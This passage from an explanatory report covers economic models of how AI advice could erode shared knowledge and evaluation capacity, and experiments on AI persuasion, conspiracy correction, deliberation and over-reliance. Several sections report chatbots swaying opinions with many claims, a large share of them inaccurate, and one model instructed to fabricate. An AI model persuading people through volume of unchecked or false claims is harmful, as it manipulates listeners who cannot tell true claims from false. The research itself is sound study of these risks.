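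To see why, suppose a small stock halves. Maintaining it now takes about a quarter as much effort, because the effort needed is roughly proportional to the square of the stock. The effort people choose to make also falls. With an elasticity of 2, it halves, which is more than enough to maintain the stock, so the stock grows back. With an elasticity of 6, it falls to an eighth, which is too little, so the stock shrinks further.

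| Elasticity of effort | Accuracy of AI advice | Shared knowledge in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any | Settles above zero, but lower the more accurate the advice |
| Above 4 | Below a threshold | Stays high if it starts high enough; otherwise falls to zero |
| Above 4 | Above the threshold | Falls to zero wherever it starts |

An elasticity above 4 means that effort responds strongly to the reward. At 5, a 10% fall in the reward would reduce effort by about 41%. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the actual elasticity, and they say professional standards, such as a minimum number of years of medical training, tend to make effort less elastic. They also don't give the accuracy threshold as a score on any real test, so nobody can use the model to tell whether today's AI systems have passed it.

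In the model, welfare usually rises with the AI's accuracy at first, since people get better advice, and falls later, when the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit of further improvements. In the high-elasticity case, the long-run level of knowledge drops suddenly at the threshold. A society that had lost only a little knowledge as its AI improved could therefore lose the rest after one more improvement.

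### Why pooling helps, and why a cap is difficult

Better pooling of what people learn has the opposite effect to AI advice. If one programmer's solution reaches a million others instead of a thousand, the same effort produces more general knowledge. That makes everyone's own effort more worthwhile, so people put in more. Acemoglu and colleagues find that better pooling raises welfare, raises the AI accuracy a society can tolerate before collapse, and lowers the stock of knowledge it needs to avoid the trap. But for very large groups, the tolerable accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the group's size, so a group of a thousand people would have to grow to a million to double the accuracy it can tolerate.

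AI might do some of this pooling itself. In an extension of the model, more accurate AI also spreads general knowledge more widely. Shared knowledge still shrinks as accuracy rises, unless pooling improves fast enough to offset the fall in effort.

Another remedy is to make the AI's advice less accurate on purpose. The best such policy in the model withholds the advice until shared knowledge has recovered, then permanently caps the advice's accuracy. The Stone Center summary says that this two-phase policy is generally necessary, but the paper says the first phase is unnecessary if shared knowledge starts high enough. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that no developer has an incentive to make its product worse, and that a cap would need international agreement on how to measure accuracy.

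The margin for error might also be small. Where collapse is possible and groups are very large, the best level of accuracy is at least 80% of the level at which collapse occurs, so a regulator who overshot the best level by a quarter would reach or pass the threshold. Capping accuracy at the best level would also take considerable governance capacity, which may itself have declined.

### Which assumptions matter most

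Kallel and El Louadi object that nobody has measured the elasticity that collapse depends on, and they call it the most important thing to measure. They suggest studying how public contributions change as companies introduce AI assistants at different times. But they define the elasticity differently, as the response of effort to AI accuracy rather than to the reward for effort, so their study would be informative but its result couldn't be compared directly with the threshold of 4.

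They also object that AI can produce general knowledge. AlphaFold, an AI system, has predicted protein structures that anyone can use. AI can also help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so that other people learn more from less work by the doctor. If these contributions grew fast enough as AI improved, shared knowledge could rise.

In one extension of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues let AI generate "synthetic data" that adds a fixed amount to general knowledge each period. General knowledge then can't fall to zero, though more accurate advice still lowers it. They think AI can add knowledge this way where a computer can check the answer, as in games and formal proofs, but is less likely to in open-ended subjects. Much of AI governance is open-ended. Keeping this amount fixed is an important assumption, because AI that gives better advice might also make more discoveries.

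Another extension weakens the link between the two kinds of knowledge. If a 10% cut in effort reduced people's contribution to general knowledge by only about 5%, collapse would require an elasticity above 8.

Kallel and El Louadi expect AI advice to deteriorate as the knowledge behind it shrinks, and treat this as the model's most distinctive prediction. In the original equations, though, the accuracy of the advice is fixed, and people with very little general knowledge get excellent advice that they can't use. If the advice did get worse, people's own effort would become more valuable again, which would partly counteract the loss of knowledge. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and colleagues, 2026) does model this kind of decline, with AI systems getting worse by training on text that earlier systems wrote. In that model,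 using AI can be sensible for each person and still leave everybody worse off.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the generations in Acemoglu and colleagues' model are identical and never overlap, and argues that overlapping generations would change the conclusions about stability. This objection seems reasonable, because the model leaves out a reason for older people who care about the young to pass on what they know, even if it doesn't help with their own decisions.

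The model is about knowledge in general, so it may not apply to AI governance at all. In the model, people learn in order to make better decisions for themselves. Voters have little such reason to study AI policy, because one vote almost never decides an election, so there is less effort for AI advice to displace. Professionals do have such reasons, but Kallel and El Louadi expect licensing, legal liability and reputation to sustain their effort. The model probably fits best where someone learns about AI only because a task requires it, such as a legislator's aide reading up before a single vote.

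Governments and universities also pay some people to produce general knowledge about AI. If their funding doesn't depend on how good AI advice is, their work would enter the equation as synthetic data does, and would prevent a complete collapse but not a smaller decline among everyone else.

### When evaluators can't keep up

*Epistemic Capital and Two-Trap Growth in the AI Era* (Nguyen, 2026) models the ability to judge more directly. It divides the world's knowledge into original work and derivative work, which recombines what already exists and includes AI-generated text. Q is the share that is original. Researchers build on what they read, so original research becomes less productive as Q falls.

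Telling the two apart takes what Nguyen calls epistemic capital. Its public part, E, covers peer review, shared benchmarks and public detection tools. At 0 evaluators can't tell original from derivative work, and at 1 they always can. E changes over time as follows:

Change in E = λ × ℓ^η × Q^σ − (δ₀ + δ₁ × (1 − Q)) × E

The first part is replenishment. ℓ is the share of society's labour that goes into public evaluation, and λ converts it into capacity. Nguyen sets the exponent η at 0.5, so doubling the effect takes four times the labour. Q^σ reflects the idea that evaluators learn from existing work, so poor material makes them worse judges. With σ at 1.5, replenishment falls proportionally faster than Q.

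The second part is loss, which is proportional to E. Even with no derivative work, capacity is lost at a rate δ₀ of 3% a year. The rate rises by δ₁ × (1 − Q) as derivative work accumulates, because its volume overwhelms evaluators. With δ₁ at 0.05, the loss would reach 8% a year if no work were original.

E therefore combines two effects. Evaluators who learn from bad material become worse at judging, and evaluators who have too much to read can't keep up.

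Everyone benefits from public evaluation whether or not they pay for it, so Nguyen assumes that without government action nobody pays. That makes ℓ zero, so replenishment stops and E can only fall. Companies still build private detection tools because buyers will pay more for certified work, but in his simulation these tools delay the loss by only about 2.3 years.

This leads to what he calls the governance trap. "Governance" here means screening a body of knowledge and certifying what passes, which is much narrower than AI governance. Screening depends on evaluators' ability to judge. Below a certain level of E, even screening everything can't certify good material as fast as new derivative work dilutes it. A second trap, the derivative trap, begins when Q is so low that original research starts to shrink, which lowers Q further.

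In the main simulation, the governance trap closes after 15.1 years and the derivative trap after 24.0. For the roughly nine years in between, original research would still be growing, but screening could no longer prevent its eventual decline. Standard statistics might not reveal the problem, because poor evaluators count derivative work as original. When the derivative trap closes, measured growth in original knowledge is 2.7% a year, while true growth is about −1%.

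Nguyen therefore concludes that governments should pay for evaluation before they rely on screening, and put both in place before they subsidise research. Moderate screening on its own raises welfare by the equivalent of 1.8% of consumption, but leaves evaluators right only about 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Paying for evaluation as well raises their accuracy to about 76% and the welfare gain to 3.9%.

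### An illustrative calculation

A simplified version of the equation shows how a modest fall in Q can cause a larger fall in E. Suppose society keeps a constant amount of labour in public evaluation, so that replenishment doesn't stop. E then settles where replenishment equals loss. The numbers below are made up for illustration and are not Nguyen's estimates:

E = 0.1 × Q² / (0.1 + 0.2 × (1 − Q))

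If everything is original, Q is 1, and E is 0.1 / 0.1 = 1. If Q is 0.775:

1. Q² is 0.775 × 0.775, or about 0.601.
2. Replenishment is 0.1 × 0.601, or about 0.060.
3. The derivative share is 1 − 0.775 = 0.225, which adds 0.2 × 0.225 = 0.045 to the rate of loss.
4. The total rate of loss is 0.1 + 0.045 = 0.145.
5. E is 0.060 / 0.145, or about 0.41.

So when 22.5% of the material is derivative, evaluators lose about 59% of their capacity. Worse material alone would reduce E to 0.60 and faster loss alone to 0.69, and multiplying these gives 0.41. If Q suddenly fell to 0.775 and stayed there, E would take just under five years to fall halfway to its new level.

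The result depends a good deal on the numbers. With Nguyen's own values for σ and the rates of loss, and enough labour to keep E at 1 when everything is original, E would settle at about 0.50. E would recover if Q returned to 1, so the equation produces a trap only if we also assume that low E stops people from raising Q again.

### How much weight the nine years can bear

0.775 is a doubtful measure of quality. Nguyen cites an estimate by Liang and colleagues that AI had modified 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024, and treats the remaining 77.5% as the share of good material. But a researcher who asks a chatbot to improve the English in her abstract hasn't made her discovery less original, and plenty of people write derivative papers without help. His simulation starts from a Q of 0.85, which he considers conservative, but this rests partly on the same reading of AI-edited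 text.

Some of his other evidence has a similar problem. To estimate how far judgement depends on Q, he uses a fall of about 20 percentage points in the accuracy of software that detects AI-written text. Detecting who wrote a text is different from judging whether its ideas are new. He bases the 3% annual loss on microbiology journals, which had to contact 6.8 potential reviewers per manuscript in 2022, up from 4.8 in 2016. Reviewers may have been busier rather than less able, and most of the increase came before ChatGPT.

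The model fits poorly with data on retractions. It implies that derivative work takes about 14.7 years on average to detect, whereas randomly generated papers were typically retracted after about a year and a half. Nguyen replies that retractions catch only the most blatant cases, which is plausible, but it means that we can learn little from this check about less blatant ones.

The gap between the traps ranges from about 4 to 12 years when Nguyen varies the assumptions one at a time. A more important assumption in the main simulation is that research that doesn't rely on the existing literature, such as experiments and direct observation, contributes nothing. If such research could sustain even 8% of normal research productivity, the derivative trap would disappear. Nguyen says the governance trap would remain, but it would matter much less because original research would no longer face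 a collapse that screening had to prevent.

The assumption that nobody pays for public evaluation is also too strong for AI. Governments already fund some of it, including the US testing centre. They may spend far too little, but that leaves E at a lower level rather than making it decay steadily towards zero.

AI evaluators could change the result in either direction. If their accuracy didn't depend on the quality of existing work, as with software that checks mathematical proofs, they would weaken the link between Q and E that makes the trap hard to escape. When Nguyen makes that link much weaker by setting σ to 0.5, a determined effort can rebuild evaluation even after both traps have closed. But AI evaluators that learned from the same poor material as people did might repeat its mistakes. Nguyen also accepts that a country could import detection tools from places where evaluation had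 stayed strong, which his model doesn't allow.

### When AI learns from the people it advises

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the AI's advice doesn't depend on what its users believe. Real language models learn from people's writing and ratings, and in turn influence what people think. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines how this feedback loop could affect a group of users who are all trying to estimate the same unknown number.

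Each user takes her own imperfect measurements. An AI system combines the users' estimates and reports the result, which each user treats as an independent opinion. But the result already includes her own estimate, so she counts her evidence twice and becomes too confident. The AI system then learns from her new, overconfident estimate, and the process repeats.

The group settles on a false answer if

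(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is the weight the AI system gives each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives the AI system's. Each trip round the loop then returns more than went in. Old evidence multiplies while new measurements only add to it, so chance errors from the first few rounds eventually swamp everything learned later.

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 would be enough for the group to go wrong. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, which makes this condition harder to meet. If the AI system gave each of the 100 users a weight of 0.01, the group would go wrong only if users trusted the AI more than themselves. The group would also be safer if users realised that the AI had learned from them, or checked its claims against other evidence.

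Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people with a small language model, giving them opinions on four contested topics from an online debating forum. After repeatedly consulting an AI "authority" that had read all their opinions, the simulated people converged on views near one extreme or the other. But they never received new evidence, and language models simulating people may defer to an authority more readily than people do.

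The same researchers also analysed about 838,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downward when the site switched to newer versions. Over the whole period, though, variety on these subjects fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. Among the most active users, all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two falls were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occur. Less variety doesn't necessarily mean worse judgement, since people also converge when they learn that one answer is right.

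Two later models suggest that the design of the feedback loop between people and AI matters. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026), Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find that an AI system that updates too quickly on people's current beliefs can't reliably improve learning across a broad range of conditions, but one that updates slowly can. They also find that several systems trained on local or specialised data do better than a single system for everyone. These findings qualify the case for pooling, because the beliefs that AI pools may partly reflect its own earlier output.

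*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a model by Collins and colleagues in which people can either learn for themselves or copy an AI system that tracks the population's average. The model builds on Rogers' paradox, an older result in which easy copying leaves a population no better off on average, because copiers save effort but pick up outdated knowledge. The paradox still holds when AI is added, but disappears if people can override the AI and learn for themselves when copying fails. A society could rely heavily on AI and still benefit if people notice its failures and still know how to learn without it.

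Qiu and colleagues' model bears more directly on alignment than the others. They point out that current training methods treat human feedback as something AI systems can't influence. If the systems do influence it, a developer who trains a new system on people's ratings is partly training it on opinions that came from earlier systems, and people's approval becomes weaker evidence that the new system does what they would have wanted without that influence.

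## Experiments on whether AI changes people's beliefs

Qiu and colleagues' feedback loop depends on how much weight people give to what an AI system tells them. Psychologists and political scientists have measured something close to this by asking people their opinions before and after they talk with an AI system. These conversations clearly change opinions. Most of the experiments didn't try to establish whether the conversations also make people worse at judging, which is much harder to do.

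### How the experiments work

In a typical experiment, a participant rates her agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. She then exchanges messages for about ten minutes with an AI system, usually one instructed to argue for a particular side, and rates her agreement again.

The change in her rating isn't enough to show that the AI changed her mind. People sometimes answer differently the second time after thinking about the question, and those who first gave unusually high or low answers tend to give answers closer to the average. Researchers therefore randomly assign some participants to a control group. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, the control group watched a video on an unrelated topic. If agreement afterwards averages 62 among people who discussed the policy and 52 in the control group, the effect is 10 percentage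 points.

A 10-point effect could mean that everyone moved by 10 points or that a few people moved by much more, so it doesn't show that one person in ten changed sides. Some researchers question participants again weeks or months later, because a change in opinion matters more if it lasts until an election.

### Why facts persuade, even false ones

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three such experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for one side of a political issue drawn from a set of 707. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9 points compared with the control group. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to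 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The researchers also found that training a model with ten times as much computing power made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average, which is surprising given how much people worry about personalised propaganda. Later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

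Persuasiveness also depended on the model's instructions. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinions by 8.3 points, while one told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. A model told to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than the one told only to be persuasive.

But the more persuasive methods tended to produce less accurate claims. When the newer version of GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

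Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether lying makes a model more persuasive by telling one large model to make up information. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims seems to matter more than whether they are false. David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that a model under pressure to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

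Persuasive AI would also be hard to confine to a few companies. The researchers took a small, freely available model and added a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies. This raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, at least as large as that of the older version of GPT-4o. Rules that covered only frontier developers would not apply to systems like this.

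Rand, Hause Lin and others also ran experiments on support for political candidates, published in *Nature* in December 2025. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in the two previous elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opponents of a candidate about 10 points towards that candidate. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect remained after a month.

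Much of the chatbots' persuasive effect again came from using facts, and they became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any. In all three countries, chatbots supporting candidates on the right made more inaccurate claims, although every chatbot had instructions to stick to the facts. So campaigns could unintentionally spread false claims through chatbots, and those on one side could spread more than those on the other.

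*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that a chatbot conversation of up to about eight minutes was no more persuasive than a real video, a minute long or less, of a person giving their view on the same issue. The researchers still estimated that persuading a voter would cost a campaign $48 to $74 with a chatbot, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 using traditional methods. However, traditional methods are currently much easier to use on a large scale.

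### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are unusually good at persuading. These experts included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The participants whom the AI and the experts tried to persuade didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI system.

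| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues sent a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, on issues they chose | 8.3 | 4.6 |
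| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The best humans achieved about two-thirds of the AI's effect. During coaching, the debaters saw their own past conversations, how far each one had shifted the other person's view, and what the AI would have written at any point. The coaching made no statistically significant difference to how persuasive they were.

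The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The rules may have slowed the debaters somewhat by preventing them from pasting in prepared text, but people can't do that in most conversations either.

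The researchers also gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. People who talked to the AI gave about 21p more than a control group, and people who talked to the canvassers gave about 7p more than the control group.

What changes people's opinions does not necessarily change their behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues used AI to try to get 14,779 people to change their views, sign real petitions or give money. The AI had sizeable effects on what people did, but the researchers found no evidence that its effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. The best strategy for changing attitudes was worse at prompting action than all eight strategies designed to prompt it. A 10-point shift in support for an AI law is therefore weak evidence that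 anyone would write to a legislator about it.

### Correcting false beliefs

Persuasion can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. An AI system then argued against the theory. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) in one experiment and 1.15 in another. These are large effects, and the researchers reported that they were still present two months later. Many psychologists had doubted that a short conversation could do this, because they thought such beliefs met social or emotional needs and so wouldn't change in response to evidence.

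People might have changed their minds because they deferred to a machine they saw as neutral, or because they enjoyed a patient conversation with someone who didn't mock them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested possible explanations in *Just the Facts* by removing one possible cause at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. The effect persisted when they told people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, roughly halved the length of the AI's replies, or replaced the conversation with a single message about the person's own reasons. It shrank substantially only when they instructed the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

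Waldron describes another study by the same group in which AI-written arguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought a human expert had written them. Together, these results suggest that people were responding to the arguments and not just deferring to AI. This is encouraging for governance capacity, because people who respond to evidence can in principle correct a mistaken decision.

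The single-message result is harder to reconcile with the 2025 experiments, in which conversation was clearly more persuasive than a written message. One difference is that the message about conspiracy theories addressed reasons the reader had just given. But personalisation added very little in the 2025 experiments, so this may not be the whole explanation.

These experiments mainly measured belief in the theory under discussion. Someone could drop a false belief about the moon landings without becoming any better at assessing the next theory she hears. Costello and other colleagues reported in a separate 2026 paper that language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Whether AI corrects people or misleads them depends heavily on its instructions, which users usually can't see.

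### Helping groups agree

AI can also help people deliberate with one another. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2024. Their system, the Habermas Machine, takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how public discussion can make decisions legitimate. It works roughly as follows:

1. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a question.
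2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's view.
3. A second model predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft, and the system puts forward the one likely to win the broadest support.
4. Members criticise the statement, and the system revises it.

According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), 5,734 UK residents took part, and they rated the AI's statements as clearer, fairer and more informative than those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the AI's statements. Groups were also less divided afterwards. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that after the round of criticism, the system gave minority views more weight than their numbers would justify.

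These results are about agreement, and a group can agree on something false. A system that looks for statements people will endorse does not directly select for accuracy. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites an objection from a scholar named Volpe that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. The objection matters in AI governance because someone who refuses to endorse a reassuring statement about a safety test may be the only person to have noticed a flaw in it.

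The Habermas Machine may also widen participation less than hoped. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI reduces the mediator's work, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. This would probably matter more in a consultation on AI policy than in one on bus routes, because many of the people on one side of the argument would stay away.

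People who take part in organised deliberation learn a good deal about the policies they discuss, but a citizens' assembly usually has only 50 to 200 members. In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) want AI to summarise, translate and moderate so that many more people can take part, while leaving the thinking and the decisions to them. If people learn mostly by working through disagreements, they would learn much less if an AI system did that work for them.

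### Experiments about AI policy

Few experiments have asked people about AI policy itself. The largest is probably *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), in which 4,088 Americans discussed 65 proposals with one of six leading models. About half the proposals concerned AI chatbots, such as how human-like they should be and what sources they should use. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone.

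Hewitt and colleagues compared the results with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. After people talked to AI, their opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in the polls. The control group, who chatted with AI about travel, showed no such pattern. The models seem to have moved people roughly where a careful discussion would have, which is among the best evidence that ordinary use of AI can help people form a view on AI policy.

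This evidence is still indirect. Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can reach the same opinion by very different routes, and they didn't test whether participants understood the issues better. The deliberative polls also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, while the AI conversations did not. That may be because poll participants had to listen to people who disagreed with them.

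On average, participants' answers changed by 1.3 points on a 10-point scale for proposals about AI and by 0.9 for other political questions. These figures are partly noise, because they measure changes in individual answers without subtracting the control group's changes. Still, if fewer people had settled views about AI, answers about it would be expected to change more. The six models had very similar effects, so a voter who consulted a second model to check the first would have got less independent advice than she might think.

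For *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked 746 Americans to divide a budget among four priorities on an AI safety topic. Each participant tried three methods: joining a discussion with AI agents, sending an AI agent to speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI system that made the decision. Participants preferred to take part themselves, rating that method 7.6 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single system.

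Participants' own budgets changed by 15.4 percentage points on average when they joined the discussion and by 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. No control group set the budget twice without discussion, so it is unclear how much of this change was due to persuasion. Someone with only a vague idea of how to divide a budget might give quite different figures ten minutes later. The difference between the two methods is more informative, and suggests that people reconsider their views somewhat more when they take part themselves.

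Anthis and colleagues also ran nearly 6,000 discussions among AI agents that represented simulated people. Agents instructed to write at greater length or to be less cooperative had more influence on the final budget. If governments used such agents to consult the public, people who knew how to instruct them would get more of what they wanted. About 80% of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

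None of these researchers tried to change the minds of legislators, regulators or the people who test AI systems. The expert debaters and canvassers did the persuading. Officials might be harder to persuade than people in an online survey, because they have colleagues to consult and more at stake. Evidence on whether knowledge protects people is limited. In the contest with expert humans, AI's lead was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how far either group of participants moved.

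### From a survey to a policy debate

Researchers pay participants to have these conversations, whereas a campaign has to win people's attention. If a chatbot moves everyone who uses it by 10 points but only 2% of voters talk to it, average opinion moves by 0.2 points. An advertisement that moves viewers by half a point and reaches 60% of voters would move average opinion more, by 0.3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues thought in 2025 that attention might be the most important limit on AI persuasion, and the later experiments don't remove that limit.

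The limit applies less to unplanned influence. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and the models in *DeliberationBench* changed opinions without instructions to do so. If AI shifts public opinion on a large scale, it may well do so through assistants that people consult for other reasons. In that case, how developers train those assistants would matter more than the instructions campaigns give them.

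The effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 of the people who had discussed political issues, most of them about ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about whether to donate.

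How much this fading matters depends on the decision. A shift that lasts a week could affect a public consultation that closes that week, or a legislator who reads a poll before a vote. It would do little to the public's long-term ability to judge AI. Repeated conversations might sustain or strengthen an effect, but the follow-up didn't test that. People who use an assistant every day are the obvious group to study.

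In most of these experiments, one side also gets about ten minutes with no one to contradict it. An argument over an AI bill would have campaigns on both sides. If both had equally good AI systems, their effects on average opinion might roughly cancel out, but the listener's task would still be harder. If each side's chatbot made 37 factual claims, as the AI did in the contest with debaters, she would have 74 to check.

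Access to persuasive AI might also be unequal. Hackenburg and colleagues think cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots campaigns compete with richer opponents, but they also point out that the companies that build the best models can decide which positions people may use them to promote. Most industries that face regulation have to hire advocates, whereas AI developers would own the most persuasive tools available and could refuse to let their opponents use them.

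### Whether people end up better informed

People should change their minds when they learn something relevant, so a changed opinion is not a sign of worse judgement. In the experiment that Page cites, people who used AI to research political questions became better informed. To tell learning from manipulation, researchers have to look at what the AI said and how people interpreted it.

The most worrying result comes from the contest between AI and expert humans, in which participants seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false. Their sense that the other side had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Their feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* draws a similar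 lesson from the voter experiments, which is that AI persuades equally well whether it is telling the truth or lying.

This was also true of human persuaders' claims, so AI didn't create the weakness. AI does increase the amount of persuasion, and whether that makes things worse depends on what the AI replaces. Some models were more accurate than the humans in the contest, and others were much less accurate. Someone who would otherwise have read a misleading leaflet might be better off talking to a chatbot.

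*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* describes how persuasive AI could harm people even if they reason as well as before. Suppose half the claims in a debate are true, and arguments for true claims convince a listener 80% of the time while arguments for false ones convince her 20% of the time. Four out of five claims that convince her are then true. If AI makes the arguments for false claims convincing 80% of the time too, only half the claims that convince her are true, and being convinced is no better a guide to the truth than a coin toss. This would be a relative shortfall rather than an absolute decline, because the arguments have changed while her ability has stayed the same.

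The numbers are invented, and the real situation is probably less bleak because readers can check sources and some claims are easy to test. The experiments on conspiracy theories show that accurate evidence can overcome false beliefs, at least when no one presents equally fluent evidence for the other side. But outsiders are most likely to accept a persuasive argument in place of evidence when they can't easily check the claim, as with developers' safety tests.

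Warning people is one possible defence. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants read a general warning before they talked to a model that tried to change their views, and it gave them some protection. Knowing that an AI system is trying to persuade them may not be enough to protect people. The participants in Lin and colleagues' voter experiments knew this, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and their views still shifted. Costello and colleagues also told conspiracy believers in advance that the AI would try to persuade them, and their views shifted too.

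An effective warning could also do harm if it made people more suspicious of everything an AI system said, because they would then resist corrections as well as false claims. A better test of a warning would be whether people who had read it rejected more false claims while still accepting true ones.

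## Experiments on judging with AI help, and after it is removed

In most of the persuasion experiments, the AI system argued for one side of a question. People more often use AI for tasks such as answering a question, summarising a document or reading a scan. This can affect their judgement, because they may accept wrong advice, make less effort while help is available, and do worse when they later have to manage without it.

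Under the definition in *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, people are deskilled only if they do worse without AI help because they have lost abilities they already had. An official who accepts a faulty AI summary may still be able to find the fault, and might do so if she had a reason to look. If she has forgotten how, a reason won't be enough, and she will need retraining from someone who still knows.

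### Accepting wrong answers

When AI advice is good, it is hard to tell over-reliance from common sense. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, therefore chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Only some participants could consult the AI, but all could decline to answer.

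In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people with AI declined 6% of the time. In a repeat of the experiment, the rates were 44% and 3%. The researchers then asked another 812 people how confident they were in each answer. They told half of this group that they would earn 10 cents for a correct answer, lose 10 cents for a wrong one, and lose nothing for declining.

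| Condition | Declined to answer | Answered correctly | Average confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

On these figures, the average participant playing for money would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions with AI and about 8 cents without it. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the AI must have replaced some answers that people would have got right on their own.

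Playing for money helped a little. People asked for advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and got more answers right. In a later experiment, reminding people of the stakes before every question raised the share of questions that AI users declined from 2% to 8%, still far below the 41% among people playing for money without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their capacity to do so. The improvement under such small stakes supports this, but the experiments don't show how much people would improve with larger stakes.

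In the last experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as AI summaries now do in search engines. With no money at stake, people declined to answer 1% of the time when shown the advice, compared with 35% without AI. People who could choose whether to consult AI also hardly ever declined to answer, so having that choice may not protect people much.

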